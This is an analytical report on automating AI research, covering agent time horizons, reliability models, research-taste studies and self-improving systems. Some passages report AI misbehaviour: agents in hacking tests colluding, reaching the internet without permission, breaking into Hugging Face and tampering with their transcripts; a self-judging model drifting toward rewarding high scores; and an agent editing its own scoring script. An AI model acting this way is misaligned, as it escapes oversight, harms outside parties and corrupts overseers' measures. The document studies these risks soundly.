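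The agent then attempted each task six times, and METR looked for runs that had cheated. Finally, METR fitted a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which p(t) is 80 percent.

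A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always completed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

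METR's professionals also came to each task with little background, like new employees. Someone who already knew the code might need much less than 27 hours.

### The November 2026 results

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now have 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for the period since 2019.

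The exact horizons are very uncertain. METR's older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The new set includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates, according to Newsroom America.

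*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every treatment of the human timings it tried. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The effect on forecasts is smaller, because at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

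The choice of tasks may be the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of statistical method, according to an analysis for METR (2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, equal multiples of length were about equally hard. But none of the older tasks Fithian analysed was longer than 30 hours, so this gives little idea of how hard it will be to go from 27 hours to 270.

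METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but the 80 percent horizons appear much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's AI use. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80 percent horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with six or seven hours on the benchmarks.

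Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this gap. Employees know their company's code, so a job that takes them 12 minutes might take one of METR's professionals an hour or more. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth were, no model could succeed on 80 percent of them, however short the tasks. Even so, a factor of 33 is too large for a company to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job it can safely hand over.

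### A constant chance of failure

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* offers a simple way to get from a horizon to the chance of finishing a longer project. Suppose that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that the chance of a fatal error is the same for every hour of work. The chance of success then halves with each additional h hours, much as a radioactive sample decays:

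p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With h at 27 hours, the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of ruining the project in each hour of work, measured by the time a human would need. It succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. On a 200-hour project, or five working weeks, its chance of success is 0.6 percent.

To complete a 160-hour project 80 percent of the time, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of about 497 hours. That is 4.2 doublings away, which would take about 15 months if horizons keep doubling at the November pace.

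Even if horizons grow steadily, the change could look abrupt to a lab that cares mainly about long projects. In this model, the chance of finishing the 200-hour project rises from 0.6 percent to 28 percent after two doublings and to 73 percent after four, which would take about 14 months. Such a fast rise is a good reason to think reliability might mark a transition.

### Where the data depart from the model

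Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate, no longer believes in it. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis, which adds one parameter, k:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, clustered around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. Progress had come from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

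For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two versions give quite different results:

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Chance of finishing a 200-hour project | 0.6% | 10% |
| Wait until 80% success on 160 hours | 15 months | 19 months |
| Wait until 99% success on 160 hours | 31 months | 46 months |

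The falling failure rate makes the agent better at very long projects than the simple model predicts, but worse at short tasks. Ord reports a k of about 0.37 for people. A person with that k and the same 27-hour horizon would finish the 200-hour project about 23 percent of the time, so a person and an agent with equal horizons are not equally likely to finish long projects.

The 99 percent figures deserve very little trust. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

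A falling failure rate does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because the analysis compares tasks of different lengths and does not track when an attempt went wrong. If an agent cannot do some kinds of task and nearly always succeeds at others, its average success rate will fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. GPT-5 always completed a third of the tasks and never completed another third, which fits this explanation quite well. Some apparent unreliability may therefore be due to a missing ability, which reducing careless errors would not fix.

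The simple model also treats every error as final, whereas agents can notice mistakes and recover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found small gains in reliability, but they deliberately measured it separately from how often an agent succeeds, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

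### Building long projects from short steps

Recovery from mistakes need not depend on the agent that made them. Suppose a lab divides a 200-hour project into 200 one-hour steps, checks each one, and has an agent redo any step that fails the check. If a step succeeds with probability q and the check catches a fraction d of errors without rejecting good work, an accepted step is correct with probability

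q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

With a constant failure rate and a 27-hour horizon, q is about 97.5 percent. Without checks, the project succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, as before. The success rate rises to about 8 percent if checks catch half of the errors, 59 percent if they catch 90 percent, and 95 percent if they catch 99 percent.

Redoing the rejected steps adds less than 3 percent to the work, not counting the checks. Reaching 95 percent without checks would require the horizon to double between six and seven times, which would take about two years at the current pace. Good checks therefore substitute for a large improvement in the agent's own reliability.

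Notes let a new agent see what earlier ones tried and continue from there, so no single agent has to keep track of the whole project. A team can also give the same step to several agents and compare their answers.

These methods work best against random slips. Asking again does not help if the agent fails a task every time. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, so a reviewer could miss the same errors that the author made, and two agents might agree on the same wrong answer. Dividing the work does not help by itself either. If k is 0.6, a one-hour step fails about 9 percent of the time, and even with checks that catch 99 percent of errors, the 200-step project succeeds only 82 percent of the time.

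Teams of agents can also fail in ways a single agent can't. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate hacking tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Checks that only test whether each agent has finished its task would not catch this kind of failure, and retrying the task would not undo the damage.

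### Two very long proofs

Mathematics provided the best demonstrations of this approach in 2026. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

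To make such a proof, agents translate the argument into a formal language and divide it into many smaller results, called lemmas. A program called a proof checker accepts a lemma only if every step follows. Agents can then use each other's lemmas without reading the proofs, and a failed attempt wastes time but leaves no error behind. In the calculation above, this is equivalent to catching every error, so the length of the project no longer reduces its chance of success. Success depends instead on whether some agent can eventually prove each lemma.

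These projects are strong evidence that agents with horizons of about a day can complete weeks of work correctly. It is less clear that either project was a single long task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each solve one. The lemmas of a large proof are more connected, since a badly chosen definition can force agents to redo everything that uses it, but a proof is still unusually easy to divide into checkable pieces.

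The agents could also follow an argument that mathematicians had already completed, and people directed both projects. Even a perfect proof checker cannot confirm that a formal statement means what its authors intended, so someone still has to read the main statement and its definitions. That is far less work than reading 15,000 pages, but most research has no equivalent shortcut.

### Work without a proof checker

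In the example of the filtered web pages, the code ran and the repeated runs agreed, but the comparison was unfair. Checking each step separately would probably have missed this. An agent that accepted the result might spend weeks on careful experiments that depended on it. When someone noticed the flaw, the lab would have to discard most of the project, even though nearly every step had been done well.

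Models are also weaker at work that nobody can check automatically. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. More attempts would not have helped much unless the models could tell a useful evaluation from a useless one.

Repeating a large training run can also be very expensive, and Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more. A company therefore can't repeat one whenever a reviewer has doubts, and tests on small models will miss a problem that appears only at full size.

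Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This is consistent with METR's trend, which would put the 50 percent horizon at about 1,100 hours by then, or more than six months of full-time work. But that trend comes from tasks with checkable answers. For projects with checkable results, checks and retries may make weeks of reliable work possible well before any single agent has such a horizon. For other projects, a longer horizon will help only to the extent that agents also get better at noticing when a plausible result is wrong.

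## Research taste

A lab whose agents could finish any project would still have to decide which projects to start. That takes research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile questions and experiments and make sense of the results. AI companies have been slow to hand these decisions to agents. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) notes that when METR assessed how four frontier labs used agents, it saw no sign that any lab let agents decide its research agenda or budget.

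The argument that research taste is the missing ability rests on the limited supply of chips. Once AI can write any code and run any experiment, chips limit how many experiments a lab can run, and the main way to learn more from those chips is to choose better experiments. Sceptics reply that a lab could test everything at small scale with little compute, or that taste will improve with ordinary training like every other skill.

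### The parts of taste

"Taste" covers several abilities, and a system could have some without the others. Suppose a team has chips for a month of experiments and a model that loses track of long documents. The team needs five kinds of judgment:

- Choosing problems: whether this weakness deserves the month, or something else would improve the model more.
- Predicting outcomes: which of twenty proposed fixes are likely to work.
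- Designing informative tests: which experiment would best show whether the model has seen too few long documents or has a network that cannot use them.
- Reading ambiguous results: what to conclude when a fix helps on two tests and hurts on a third.
- Knowing when to stop: whether two weeks of tiny gains are a reason to continue or to give up.

These abilities can conflict. A researcher who cared only about success would run many pointless experiments, because people learn little from an experiment they are already sure will succeed. A yes-or-no test with even odds provides one bit of information on average, while a test whose result the researcher is 95 percent sure of provides only 0.29 bits.

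### Value per experiment

The AI Futures Project quantifies taste as the average value a researcher gains from each experiment. Research output is then roughly this value multiplied by the number of experiments, which depends on programming and chips.

Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and 5 percent of them lead to a useful improvement. If better taste raises the success rate to 15 percent, the lab finds fifteen improvements instead of five, as many as it would find by tripling its chips. If its agents instead learn to write code ten times faster, the lab still runs 100 experiments and finds five improvements, because its chips are already busy. Faster coding would help only if the new code also reduced the compute each experiment needs.

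The success rate is a slightly misleading measure, because a cautious researcher can raise it by testing only safe ideas with small benefits. Fifteen improvements of 0.1 percent are worth less than five of 1 percent. The AI Futures Project therefore measures value instead of counting successes, though value is much harder to observe.

Taste has a large influence on Lifland and colleagues' forecasts. Extending the recent trend in taste gives them a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. They also selected runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic. In the typical selected run, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. They inferred that level from the speed of progress, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of taste.

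### Many cheap experiments instead of judgment

A lab that could try every idea might not need to know in advance which ones are good. The chips for 100 large experiments could instead run 10,000 experiments a hundredth of the size, and the lab could keep whatever worked. But a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

A small experiment and a researcher's hunch both imperfectly predict how well an idea would work at full size, so one simple model can describe both. Suppose the true gains from ideas follow a bell curve, and the predictions have a correlation of ρ (rho) with them. If the lab adopts the idea with the best prediction out of n, the expected gain is ρ × m(n), where m(n) is the expected gain from the idea that is actually the best of the n. The table gives the expected gain from the adopted idea in standard deviations above an average idea.

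| Correlation with full-size result | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Testing 10,000 ideas instead of 100 raises the gain from picking the best one by only about half, while raising the correlation between small-scale and large-scale results from 0.3 to 0.9 triples it. A hundred tests at the higher correlation therefore do better than 10,000 at the lower one. Small experiments can replace judgment where results from small models predict results from large ones well, but elsewhere someone has to judge which small results to trust.

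Nobody has good data on whether results from small experiments usually hold at the frontier. Chan and colleagues say that small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales, but also that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. In one discouraging example, the weak-to-strong method produced almost no improvement in Anthropic's production system.

Judgment and small tests can also work together. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a language model that chose which candidate solutions to run on a fixed budget. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing.

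### Predicting which ideas will work

Researchers have studied prediction more than any other part of taste, partly because it is easy to score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and tested whether people and models could tell which had performed better. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance, while a language model trained on past results was right 64.4 percent of the time.

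A more recent study, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), tested predictions of how large an effect would be. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to solutions for eight old Kaggle competitions, and five models then predicted the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

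An R² of 0.49 is a correlation of 0.7, the middle row of the table. With that accuracy, running only the idea predicted to be best out of 100 is about as good as running 16 of them at random and keeping the best, which saves around 15 experiments. The real saving would probably be smaller, because in half of the cases Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse. A lab usually has to choose among ideas that are all supposed to help, which is harder.

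### Directing a series of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the best test of taste in action. To measure experimental judgment without also measuring programming skill, it had a person or model design the experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent always did the implementation. Each attempt at one of the eight new problems, such as choosing training text for a small language model, had 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts participated, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

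Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much compute a researcher needed to reach a given score. A researcher who needs 20 hours of compute to match an expert who used 40 has a compute multiplier of two. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

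The models' final scores improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Models now reach an expert's result much faster than before, but their lead over experts at the end of the 40 hours is growing more slowly.

Models were still worse than experts at interpreting ambiguous results. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through unless there was a bug.

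None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. About 72 percent of the human submissions combined known methods, 20 percent tuned an existing one, and 8 percent modified one. Forty hours on a single chip may not be enough for invention to be worthwhile.

Every problem also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, both models' multipliers fell by roughly half, with Opus 5.0 dropping from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, hiding the score makes the test more like ordinary research, where people often have to invent their own measure of progress.

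### Choosing what to work on

Evidence about choosing problems is less favourable to AI. In October, Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. The models proposed small follow-up experiments, predicted the results and ranked the proposals. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they were better than the proposals the models wrote down first. About 44 percent of the proposals were on lists of obvious follow-ups.

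*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks as human researchers but rarely found the concrete approaches that people went on to use. This measure undervalues good ideas that everyone else missed. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing their origin, the ideas that matched no human paper did worst. The gap between AI proposals and human papers was largest in the experts' ratings of how likely the work was to succeed.

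*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, just above the range expected from chance in a test of this size. The other models fell within that range.

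Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from a tendency to follow prompts closely, which might be fairly easy to correct.

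A stronger model was not necessarily a better judge, however. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after Fable 5 and were among the leading models on general agent tests, but Baig and colleagues found that both models scored near chance here.

METR's staff have also seen models show poor research judgment in practice. In June, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and prioritize the wrong information. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for its November update useful, though models are getting better at designing them. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" on this task and newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Meeting that bar apparently doesn't require designing an evaluation that METR would use.

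Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of METR's November tasks. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that much of the planning for AI risks relies on this kind of argument and offers no practical way to test the answer.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. The company compared the next steps Claude chose in a research project with those its researchers chose. Chan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can, in some situations, predict better than experts which steps are worth taking.

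### Why the results disagree

These studies differ most in what they count as the right answer. *TasteVal* and the Kaggle study use the result of an experiment, *TASTE* uses a confident expert's preference, and *IdeaTaste* relies partly on what researchers chose to publish. Models do well when judged by experimental results and poorly by the other two standards. This could mean that models lack judgment about open questions, or that experts' preferences are a poor guide to what works.

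Some evidence supports the second explanation. The experts in the 2025 study could not predict which published ideas had performed better, so a model that learned to agree with them might have learned little about research. Kanke describes an earlier comparison in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. The explanation is less convincing for METR's evaluation task, because the people judging the designs were the people who would have used them.

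Hindsight also affects the comparisons. A test built from published papers mostly leaves out ideas that failed completely, so it provides little evidence of whether a model would have avoided them. Comparisons of next steps depend heavily on which moments the researchers include. If they mostly choose moments when a project took a wrong turn, almost any alternative will look better than the human decision. A fairer test would record both choices in advance and try both, which takes a lot of resources for anything larger than a small experiment.

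Experts also disagree. Before discussion, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on only 53 percent of comparisons. They had 90 minutes to assess about 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. Baig and colleagues traced 17 percent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 percent from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. More time would reduce the misreadings, but researchers would still disagree about what makes research important.

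Noise in the labels cannot explain the whole gap in *TASTE*, though. If each pair has a right answer and the experts make independent errors at the same rate, 77 percent agreement between them implies that each is right about 87 percent of the time. A model that agreed with their labels 60 percent of the time would then be right about 64 percent of the time, still far behind the experts.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of standard. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model correctly identified every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it identified 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A single score for a model's taste may therefore partly reflect how harsh the prompt was.

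### A separate faculty or ordinary learning

Research taste, which is often said to separate great researchers from competent ones, may just be what researchers learn by seeing many experiments succeed and fail. Models could then learn it the same way, and perhaps faster, since they can study far more experiments than any person. But people also often say that taste can't be taught, and if that is true, AI might master everything else and still lack it.

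For predicting outcomes, the second explanation has strong support. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model on past results, and its accuracy at picking the better of two ideas rose from 20 to 77 percent, higher than that of much larger models. The starting figure is well below chance, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer properly. But the trained model also beat chance in areas outside its training.

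Training may not be necessary to improve a model's research taste. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave models knowledge drawn from over 2,600 past experiments, which had used more than 171,000 chip-hours. This improved their ranking of new ideas, sometimes by more than switching to a different model did. When the models used the rankings to choose experiments over several rounds, the best gain they found rose by 15.8 percent with knowledge from the same research setting and by 11.6 percent with knowledge from other settings. AI companies have far larger records of their own experiments, including unpublished failures.

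Weaker evidence suggests that taste is distinct from technical skill. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) ranked 11 models on judgment in long tasks. GPT-5.5 came second on judgment but eighth on a standard programming benchmark, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came tenth on judgment and fifth on programming. But with so few models, the true correlation between the two abilities could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong. A low correlation would show only that learning to program does not automatically teach taste, and models might still be able to learn it.

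Choosing problems is the hardest part of research taste to learn from feedback. A lab may finish thousands of small experiments in a year but only a few large research programmes, and it rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Human researchers face the same shortage of feedback, which may be why they disagree so much about which problems to choose.

### Whether better taste could sustain progress

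Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9 percent, while self-sustaining progress needs 15 percent per point. Their estimate left out research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn have tried to add. The compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point makes experiment compute about 15 percent more effective.

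Improvements in AI's research taste would make progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers, provided that AI directs every experiment in the lab and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. In this calculation, taste could supply the feedback needed for self-sustaining progress only after AI had taken over nearly everything else.

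The effect on the AI Futures Project's model is just as large. That model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive faster than the last. With one forecaster's August settings, this happens in 51 percent of simulations. Using the *TasteVal* trend instead raises the figure to 88 percent and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

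Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The extrapolations assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on problems with one chip and a clear score. The superintelligence forecast also assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments. This looks doubtful because there is much less feedback on the choice of problems.

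## Checking its own work and making its own training signal

Research taste is hard to learn partly because large research choices provide so little feedback. A system that could create its own tasks and tell good answers from bad without human labels would have as much feedback as its computing power allowed. On one view, this ability would be enough to make self-improvement self-sustaining, because a model could learn the other candidate abilities, including coding, experimentation and perhaps even taste, from enough practice with a reliable score.

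The difficulty is getting a reliable score. A system that misjudges its own answers will train on its mistakes, and the next version may judge even worse.

### The gap between producing and checking

A model can learn from its own work where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A hard sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 50 attempts. If a program can pick out the correct attempt, the developers can train the model on it, and the model gradually learns to solve such problems on the first attempt. The program adds information the model lacked about which answer was right.

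Checking is easiest when a computer can test the conditions a good answer must meet. For example, it can check a formal proof, or test whether a rewritten program produces the same output in less time. Checking can be as hard as producing an answer when nobody can write those conditions down, or when finding a flaw takes as much insight as avoiding it. Running a program shows whether it works on one input, but ruling out security holes requires a reviewer to think of every possible attack. Training recipes fall in between. They can be tested quickly on a small model, but the result may not hold for a frontier model.

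Models have mostly done badly at checking their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments in which models often made their answers worse by revising them without such feedback. In other experiments, models failed to correct errors even after being told where they were. Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

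### What an imperfect check lets through

Even a fairly accurate verifier can accept mostly bad changes. Suppose one proposed change in 100 is a real improvement, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the real improvements and 5 percent of the other changes. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 90 of the 100 real improvements and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15 percent of the accepted changes are real improvements.

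A second check with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's:

| Checks | Real changes accepted | False changes accepted | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two independent checks | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Second check accepts half of the false changes that passed the first | 81 | 248 | 25% |
| Second check accepts all of them | 81 | 495 | 14% |

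Shared errors, such as the blind spots common to copies of one model, undo nearly all of the gain.

The quality of the check can decide whether a system gets better or worse. Suppose each real improvement makes the system 1 percent better and each false one makes it 0.2 percent worse. If the system considered 10,000 proposals and adopted all that passed one check, it would end up about 9 percent worse than it started. Requiring two independent checks would make it more than twice as good with the same proposals. This is perhaps the best argument that verification is the missing ability, because the proposals did not have to improve.

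But a check that is good enough now may not remain so. If real improvements became ten times rarer as research got harder, only about 25 percent of the changes that passed two independent checks would be real.

### Learning from self-made answers and tasks

Games with fixed rules provide a perfect check. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. After each game, the rules determined the winner, and the training procedure adjusted the network to predict the result better and to favour the moves that its search had preferred. The improved network then played the next games, so AlphaZero's opponent got stronger as it did. But, as Huxiu points out, people had set the rules, the reward and the training procedure. AlphaZero could only get better at those games.

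STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) brought a similar loop to language models:

1. The model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. The developers train the model on what the program kept.
4. The improved model tries again.

If the model gets a problem wrong every time, there is no correct solution to train on, so STaR gives it the answer and has it generate reasoning that leads there. The method still needs an answer key, and its check can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

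SPIN (2024) uses human-written examples in place of an answer key. The current model learns to distinguish these examples from text written by its previous version. Once the two are indistinguishable, the model has nothing more to learn, so the quality of the human examples limits how far it can improve.

Absolute Zero (2025) uses neither human-written problems nor human-written answers. A single model writes the tasks and solves them. In one kind of task, the model writes a short program and an input, a computer runs the program to get the output, and the model must predict that output without running the program. The model gets a higher reward for writing tasks that it sometimes fails, which keeps the tasks from becoming too easy. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes a related method, R-Zero, which alternates between training a "Challenger" that writes tasks and a "Solver" that attempts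 them.

Absolute Zero comes close to having a model check its own work and make its own training signal, since it needs no human tasks or labels. It works because a computer can get a definite answer by running a program, but it can't settle whether a research direction is promising that way. A model could therefore keep inventing puzzles about short programs without learning how to choose its next experiment.

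Researchers have let models judge their own answers to questions that no program can mark. The model writes several answers, grades them, and trains on the ones it graded highest. In a method called Meta-Rewarding, the model also judges its own grading. According to Huxiu, the model gradually came to favour high scores when judging its grading. The same model played every role, so there was no independent judge to correct this.

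### Agents that rewrite their own code or weights

Other systems change the software harness around a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code and tests each new version on a programming benchmark. It keeps an archive of past versions and can continue from a weaker one, because that version may lead to better ones later. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses a test instead of a proof. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports a November comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 86.7 percent and the starting agent 60.0 percent.

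In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a set of tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the research agent never sees. The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from scoring higher by using more resources, and the hidden data make it harder to succeed by exploiting the visible score.

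AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company that built the system, had spent two years developing an agent by hand, and that agent scored 0.749. The final AIDE² agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting benchmark unlike any of the tasks in the run. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

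Most of the changes affected how the agent searched for solutions and how much of its history it reread. One change repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever a single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the agent could change how its own work was scored, and an agent would need the same access to cheat. Some of the higher score may have come from this repair.

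AIDE² did not change the underlying language models. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers, and let it run itself. Training normally uses an optimiser, which calculates from many examples how to adjust the weights. Here the model wrote code to change its weights directly, then compared the edited version with the original on practice problems.

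Its best edit, a single uniform adjustment to one type of layer, raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. After the edit, fewer answers reached the length limit before finishing. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. At least part of the gain therefore came from getting the model to stop. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that such edits could teach a model anything new. Models with 4 and 9 billion weights broke themselves when they tried to edit their own weights.

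The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions and submitted one in each of the other three. Each submitted edit was better than the one before, and the best came from the eighth session. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues present this as a model that keeps improving. If the sessions were independent, three results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The sessions also relied on reference answers to grade the model's work.

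*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a method in which the edits do accumulate. The model compares its internal activity on problems it solved and problems it failed, then makes a small edit to one layer. If the edited model solves more held-out problems, it keeps the change and writes the next edit itself. The method still relies on an automatic grader to select which edits to keep.

### Did the improved systems get better at improving?

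*What Improves, Who Drives It* sets out a way to test whether a system has become better at producing improvements, and not only at its tasks:

1. Take one starting system and two improvers, the original and a revised version.
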